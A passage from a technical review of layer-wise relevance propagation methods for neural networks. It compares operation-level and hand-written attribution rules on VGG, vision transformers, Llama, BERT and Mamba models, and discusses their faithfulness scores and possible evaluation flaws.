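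Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a linear layer's output of 4, batch normalisation turns this into $2 \times (4 - 3) = 2$, and the result has 2 units of relevance. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that some LRP programs bypass normalisation. They would assign the inputs relevances of 3 and −1. If the normalisation is merged into the linear layer, the contributions become 12 and −4 with a bias of −6, and the epsilon rule assigns relevances of 12 and −4. Only the scale changes in this example, but each output in a real layer has its own shift, so the ranking of the inputs can change too.

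Pahde and colleagues measured the benefit on ImageNet photographs. They blurred the most relevant image regions first and recorded the average drop in the model's score, so higher is better. They used two standard sets of LRP rules, which treat negative contributions differently:

| Model | Epsilon-plus, original | Epsilon-plus, merged | Alpha-2-beta-1, original | Alpha-2-beta-1, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
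| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

DenseNet gained most from merging batch normalisation into convolution, but it was also the hardest to rewrite. A ReLU separates each batch normalisation from the next convolution, so Pahde and colleagues had to swap the batch normalisation with the ReLU and give the ReLU a new threshold. On EfficientNet, merging made the explanations from one set of rules much worse, so a standard form doesn't guarantee a better explanation.

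Transformers offer fewer opportunities for merging. Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance from the current input, so a program can't fold them into fixed weights. Pahde and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. An operation-level program could still standardise other parts of the graph, for instance by combining chained additions into one sum and chained multiplications into one product. autoLRP already does something similar when it rewrites fused attention as ordinary operations, so the same rules apply to fused and unfused attention.

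However, using a standard form requires choosing one. A program could always rewrite linear attention as $(QK^\top)V$, which would give the two MNIST networks the same attributions. But the AttnLRP maps for both orders had almost no correlation with leave-one-out, so standardizing on either order would make the attributions consistent but not faithful by that measure.

### Treating a block as one unit

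You et al. also propose propagating relevance through a whole attention block in one step, so that attributions would not depend on the order of multiplication inside the block. They haven't built or tested this.

*LIG* (2026) describes a related method. It applies integrated gradients to an attention module, a feed-forward block or a whole layer. For a layer, the contribution of input token $i$ to output token $j$ is

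$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,j} = \sum_d \big(z_{i,d} - z_{i,d}(0)\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j(a)}{\partial z_{i,d}}\,da$$

where $z_{i,d}$ is entry $d$ of the token's vector, $z_{i,d}(0)$ is its baseline value, and $\mathcal{L}_j(a)$ is a single number that summarises the layer's output for token $j$ at point $a$ on the way from the baseline to the real input. Dividing by the total change in $\mathcal{L}_j$ makes the contributions add up to 1. They depend only on the function the layer computes, so fused and written-out code give the same result.

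The method requires a lot of computation. With 24 layers, 100 tokens and 20 points along each path, it needs 48,000 gradient calculations, although each covers only one layer. Dividing by the total change could also produce very large shares when that change is close to zero.

Using larger blocks doesn't entirely remove the dependence on implementation, because someone still has to choose where each block ends. For the product $2 \times 3 \times 4$, integrated gradients from zero give 8 to each factor if the whole product is one block. If $2 \times 3$ is one block and the final multiplication is another, they give 6, 6 and 12, the same as the equal split. But block boundaries that follow a model's layers are more stable than the order of operations inside each block, which can change with a software update.

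### Which approach suffers more

Module-level rules can have the same problem, as batch normalisation shows. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested attribution methods on grids of four images, with a separate classifier for each image, so they knew which regions couldn't have influenced an output. With carefully chosen rules, LRP could outperform every other method they tested, but its results were sensitive to how they formulated the model. Even a repair such as Zennit's tool for merging batch normalisation works only if the programmer defined the layers in the order the model runs them.

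However, a module rule usually gives the same attributions when the computation inside the module is written differently. LXT, for example, has separate instructions for written-out and fused attention, but both multiply the gradient of the values by one half and the gradients of the queries and keys by one quarter, so the attributions match. Someone had to know that the two versions were the same calculation and work out the equivalent changes.

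Differences in how a computation is written are more likely to affect operation-level programs, because these programs apply rules at many more points and users may not know which version of the code their model runs. The same Mamba weights might use the fused scan on one computer and the loop on another. The effect also depends on the rules. A program that splits relevance proportionally at additions and holds attention weights, divisors and state parameters constant would be insensitive to most of the rewrites described here, provided it could recognise those values in each version of the code. DynamicLRP's addition rule makes attributions more sensitive to these rewrites, as does splitting relevance equally at every multiplication.

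Nobody seems to have measured the effect on a full-sized model. A simple test would be to run the same weights with fused and written-out attention, or with both versions of Mamba's state update, and correlate the two heatmaps as You and colleagues did for their small networks.

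## How faithful operation-level attribution has measured so far

All published faithfulness scores for operation-level LRP seem to come from Lee and colleagues' tests of DynamicLRP. In five of these tests, they also ran LRP with hand-written rules on the same model. DynamicLRP scored higher in two, lower in two, and the same in one.

### Perturbation tests on images

Four of the five comparisons use the perturbation score. The hand-written rules are Zennit's for VGG16 and AttnLRP's for the other models:

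| Model and data | Integrated gradients | GradSHAP | Hand-written LRP | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNette | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-b-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IMDB | 1.77 | 2.61 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wikipedia | 1.68 | 1.59 | 3.16 | 2.59 |

For VGG16, Lee and colleagues used 3,800 photographs from ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. They replaced 1,024 pixels at a time with the corresponding pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the image (Gaussian blur, $\sigma = 20$). For the vision transformer, they used 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and blurred four patches of 16 by 16 pixels at a time, ranking each patch by its most relevant pixel.

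DynamicLRP leads Zennit by about 5% on VGG16, but only because of one of the two removal orders. Removing the least relevant pixels first lowered the model's score by an average of 0.88 with DynamicLRP's ranking and 1.02 with Zennit's, so DynamicLRP was better at finding pixels that didn't matter. Removing the most relevant pixels first lowered the score by 2.65 with DynamicLRP, 2.72 with Zennit and 2.87 with SmoothGrad. A larger drop is better in this order, so SmoothGrad did best of the three and DynamicLRP did worst.

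The 0.08 lead on VGG16 must come from the rules or their settings, not from the generality of the operation-level approach. VGG16 has no attention, gates or residual connections, and almost every module in it runs as a single operation, so operation-level and module-level programs that used the same rules would produce the same heatmaps.

The result might also depend on how the pixels were removed. In Kakati and Puhan's tests on the small VMamba, most of MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP disappeared when they blurred pixels instead of replacing them with the mean colour. Lee and colleagues tried only blurring, so it's unclear whether their small lead would hold with another replacement.

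On the vision transformer, the two LRP programs have matching scores in both removal orders, while integrated gradients and GradSHAP do little better than random attributions. But DynamicLRP treated attention here much as CP-LRP does, not as AttnLRP does, and its unusual $\gamma$ of 130 for the convolution looks like the result of a search. The tie shows that a general program can match a specialised one when someone chooses its settings for the model, but it is weak evidence of how DynamicLRP would do on a new model with default settings.

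### The gap on Llama

In the text tests, Lee and colleagues masked one token at a time. For IMDB, they used a fine-tuned Llama model and explained the class it predicted. For Wikipedia, they used the base model with a context of 512 tokens and explained the score of the actual next token, whether or not the model had predicted it.

DynamicLRP's score is 15% below AttnLRP's on IMDB and 18% below on Wikipedia. It still beats both gradient methods, although its lead over GradSHAP on IMDB is about the same size as its gap to AttnLRP. Lee and colleagues write in their ICLR 2026 abstract that DynamicLRP "matches or surpasses specialised implementations", which isn't true of these two tests.

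They attribute the gap to how relevance is distributed, not to the quality of the signal. DynamicLRP spreads relevance broadly over tokens that are about equally influential, whereas AttnLRP produces sharper peaks, which they say rank-based metrics favour. They also find that the two methods highlight the same features of the text.

This explanation is incomplete, because the perturbation score depends only on the order of the tokens, not on how sharp the peaks are. If several tokens are equally influential, their order should make little difference. A broader spread can lower the score only if it also puts some tokens in the wrong order.

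DynamicLRP's addition rule could do both. In the earlier example with two residual connections, it gave word B six times as much relevance as word A, although only word A affected the result. This spreads relevance over more words, which is consistent with what Lee and colleagues observed, but it ranks the two words in the wrong order. If removing word A lowers the model's score from 1 to 0 and removing word B changes nothing, the wrong order reduces the perturbation score from 0.5 to −0.5. The effect would probably be much weaker in a trained model.

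The rule for linear layers may also be at fault. For Llama, Lee and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.0, which doubles every positive weight. AttnLRP normally uses the epsilon rule for these layers in language models, where inputs can be negative and the basic gamma rule can therefore amplify negative evidence. For example, inputs of −3 and −1 with weights of −1 and 1 contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2. If the sum has 2 units of relevance, the epsilon rule assigns 3 and −1 to the inputs. With $\gamma = 1$, the second contribution doubles to −2, while the first stays at 3 because its weight is negative. The inputs then receive 6 and −4, so the negative share is four times as large, even though the gamma rule is meant to favour positive evidence.

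Llama's normalisation layers are a third possible cause. DynamicLRP has a single rule for fused layer normalisation, but its list of operations doesn't include the root-mean-square version that Llama uses, so relevance presumably passes through each of that layer's operations separately. If DynamicLRP splits relevance equally at every product, some of it would go to the divisors. AttnLRP avoids this.

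Several experiments could show which explanation is right:

- Run DynamicLRP on the same texts with $\gamma = 0$, then with the proportional addition rule, then with constant normalisation divisors, changing one thing at a time. If the score rises to AttnLRP's level, the gap came from the rules.
- Compute the rank correlation between the two methods' attributions for each text. If Lee and colleagues are right that the signals are highly consistent, the rankings should differ mostly among tokens with similar effects.
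- Compare both methods with leave-one-out scores, which take the size of each token's effect into account. If DynamicLRP is right to treat many tokens as equally influential, it should do at least as well as AttnLRP on this test.

The first experiment would be the most useful, because it would also tell users which settings to change.

### Question answering

The fifth comparison with hand-written rules uses SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. In the questions that Lee and colleagues used, the answer is a span of words in the passage. The models score each token as a possible start or end of the answer. Lee and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.001, which makes the gamma rule almost identical to the epsilon rule, and ignored the relevance of the question's own tokens. They then checked whether the most relevant remaining token lay inside the correct answer, and whether it lay inside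 the answer that the model gave:

| Model | Answer checked | Integrated gradients | GradSHAP | AttnLRP | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | correct | 43.8% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 57.9% |
| BERT | model's own | 55.8% | 52.7% | 80.5% | 98.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | correct | 35.3% | 37.4% | – | 93.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | model's own | 13.4% | 14.3% | – | 97.5% |
| Flan-T5-large | correct | 79.8% | 79.5% | – | 95.1% |
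| Flan-T5-large | model's own | 12.7% | 15.7% | – | 98.6% |

Attributions are better scored against the model's own answer than against the correct one, because an attribution should explain what the model did even when it was wrong. On BERT, the most relevant token was almost always inside the model's answer but inside the correct answer only 58% of the time, so the two answers must have differed on at least 40% of the questions. Lee and colleagues warn that scoring against the correct answer mixes the quality of the attribution with the accuracy of the model.

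For RoBERTa and its own answers, the paper's main results give DynamicLRP 0.889, but the appendix gives 97.47%. The main table probably took its number from the wrong column, since the appendix also lists 88.95% for RoBERTa on a stricter measure, which compares the two most relevant tokens with only the first and last tokens of the model's answer. For Flan-T5, the 0.986 in the main results matches the appendix's 98.64% for the single most relevant token, so 97.5% is very likely the right figure for RoBERTa.

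The low scores of the gradient methods are harder to explain. Flan-T5's answer exactly matched the correct one for 83.65% of the questions, and for those questions a token inside one answer should also be inside the other. If integrated gradients found the correct answer 79.8% of the time, it should have found the model's answer at least 63% of the time, yet the paper reports 12.7%. The RoBERTa figures fail the same check by a smaller margin. The gradient methods' scores may cover only the questions that the model got wrong, since Lee and colleagues say that these methods degrade sharply on wrong predictions. If so, those scores would not be comparable with DynamicLRP's figures in the appendix, which cover nearly all of the roughly 5,900 questions.

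AttnLRP has no score for RoBERTa or Flan-T5 in Lee and colleagues' comparison because of a limitation in their software, not in AttnLRP's rules. DynamicLRP ran on both RoBERTa and Flan-T5-large without new code, which counts in its favour. Its 95.1% on Flan-T5-large is close to AttnLRP's earlier 94% on the larger Flan-T5-XL, but the models and training differ, so the scores can't establish which method is better.

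Even with correct numbers, this test measures something narrower than a perturbation test does, because it uses only one token per question and ignores how the others are ranked. A method could also get 100% on the model's own answers without examining anything inside the model, by always assigning all the relevance to the position in the passage whose score is being explained.

Such a method would not show why the model chose that answer, which is what a user most wants to know. Suppose the question is who founded a company, and the passage says "Maria Lopez founded the firm in 1990, and John Reed bought it in 2005". The word "founded" makes Lopez the right answer, but an attribution could rank "Lopez" first, give "founded" no relevance, and still pass.

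Lee and colleagues chose the simpler test because the model can't give an answer whose tokens have been removed, so removing them would tell us little. But one could still test whether an attribution finds the evidence for an answer by leaving the answer in place, removing the rest of the passage and the question in order of relevance, and tracking the score of the answer's position.

DynamicLRP scores higher than AttnLRP on BERT by this measure, 98.6% against 80.5%, but the lead is hard to interpret. It might come from the absolute-size rule for additions, which probably causes problems elsewhere. Residual connections carry each token's vector directly to its own output position. Under this rule, relevance flowing back along that path can't change sign at an addition, so less of it cancels before it reaches the answer token. A perturbation test on the same BERT model would show whether the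 rest of DynamicLRP's ranking is also better.

### Separating the program from its rules

All five comparisons change the rules for linear layers, additions or attention as well as the level at which the program works, and Lee and colleagues chose different settings for different models. The results therefore don't show that generality caused either the 15% to 18% drops in faithfulness in two of the Llama comparisons or the gains in others.

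The attention presets in autoLRP could allow a cleaner comparison. A researcher could run AttnLRP's rules in both autoLRP and LXT on the same BERT model and compare the attributions token by token. If they agree, then working at the level of operations does not itself make the attributions less faithful on that model. The researcher could then change autoLRP's rules one at a time to measure the effect of each. So far, autoLRP's documentation has example heatmaps but no faithfulness scores.

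As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of DynamicLRP's results either. autoLRP is a separate program with different rules, so it wouldn't be a replication even if it had published scores.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 show that researchers still adapt LRP to each architecture by hand. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* describes LRP as model-specific because its rules must suit each layer's operations. LRP was the most faithful method on every architecture in that study. For one model, which predicts how cells respond to an intervention, the researchers also replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with one that holds the attention weights constant. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.999 for relevance within the same cell and 0.946 for relevance across all cells. The attention rule can evidently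 matter a lot in one transformer and very little in another, so a few direct comparisons on familiar models are a weak guide to a new one. The other study, *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, says state-space models for images need dedicated rules and uses MambaLRP's.

### The missing Mamba comparison

Lee and colleagues report only coverage for Mamba-130m, with no perturbation score and no comparison with MambaLRP. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because Mamba's products differ more in what they do than those of any other model in the sample. It is also easy to fill, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues published MambaLRP's scores for a model of the same size on four text tasks.

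MambaLIFT provides the nearest evidence. Kakati and Puhan wrote it for one architecture, VMamba, but chose most of its rules by type of operation. They sort the model's operations into linear maps, functions of a single variable, products, additions and operations that only rearrange data. One rule for products of two factors covers carrying the state forward, reading from the state, and layer normalisation. This approach is close to what a general program would do, and MambaLIFT matched or slightly beat MambaLRP in the perturbation tests.

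The rule works in the state update because it compares the image with a reference. An ordinary equal split halves the relevance of the old state at every step. When passing relevance back to the old state, MambaLIFT multiplies it by the average of $A_t$ in the image and the reference. If $A_t$ is 0.9 in both, the factor is 0.9 and none of the old state's relevance goes to $A_t$. If $A_t$ is 0.9 in the image and 0.7 in the reference, the factor is 0.8. After ten steps, a token then keeps $(0.8/0.9)^{10}$, or about 31%, of the relevance it would have with $A_t$ held constant. With an equal split it would keep about 0.1%.

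Relevance travels a long way through the state. In several of VMamba's blocks, the relevance-weighted average distance was between 24 and 41 steps. When Kakati and Puhan cut off all paths longer than 16 steps, the heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the full version. With a limit of 64 steps, the correlation was 0.98.

They also tested whether the grouping of factors matters, as it might for any program that multiplies only two values at a time. The term that adds new input to the state is a product of three factors. Splitting it into two successive products, in any of the three possible groupings, gave heatmaps whose rank correlation with those from the direct three-factor rule was at least 0.99. For this model, at least, an operation-level program could use the grouping in the code with little effect on the heatmaps.

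So one product rule can work throughout a state-space model, which the equal split alone made doubtful. But that rule needs a reference input, which DynamicLRP doesn't use, so MambaLIFT's scores don't show how well DynamicLRP's own rules would do. The VMamba models are also simpler than Mamba-130m because they lack an output gate and their state holds only one number per channel.

Any comparison on Mamba would also need both methods to be tuned equally. On the small VMamba, LRP with a rule for normalisation but none for the state update scored 0.94, while MambaLRP scored 1.89 without the gamma rule and 3.85 with it. Although the first score comes from a different set of images from the other two, it is clear enough that tuning one setting for convolutions added about twice as much as the Mamba-specific rules did. If DynamicLRP ran with a tuned $\gamma$ and MambaLRP without one, or vice versa,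 the difference in scores would mostly reflect the tuning. Kakati and Puhan avoided this by tuning both methods on the same separate set of images.

A test on Mamba-130m should therefore use the same fine-tuned model and tuning procedure for both programs, and report scores for short and long texts separately. If DynamicLRP splits relevance equally in the state update, its score should drop sharply when the decisive words are more than a few dozen tokens from the end.
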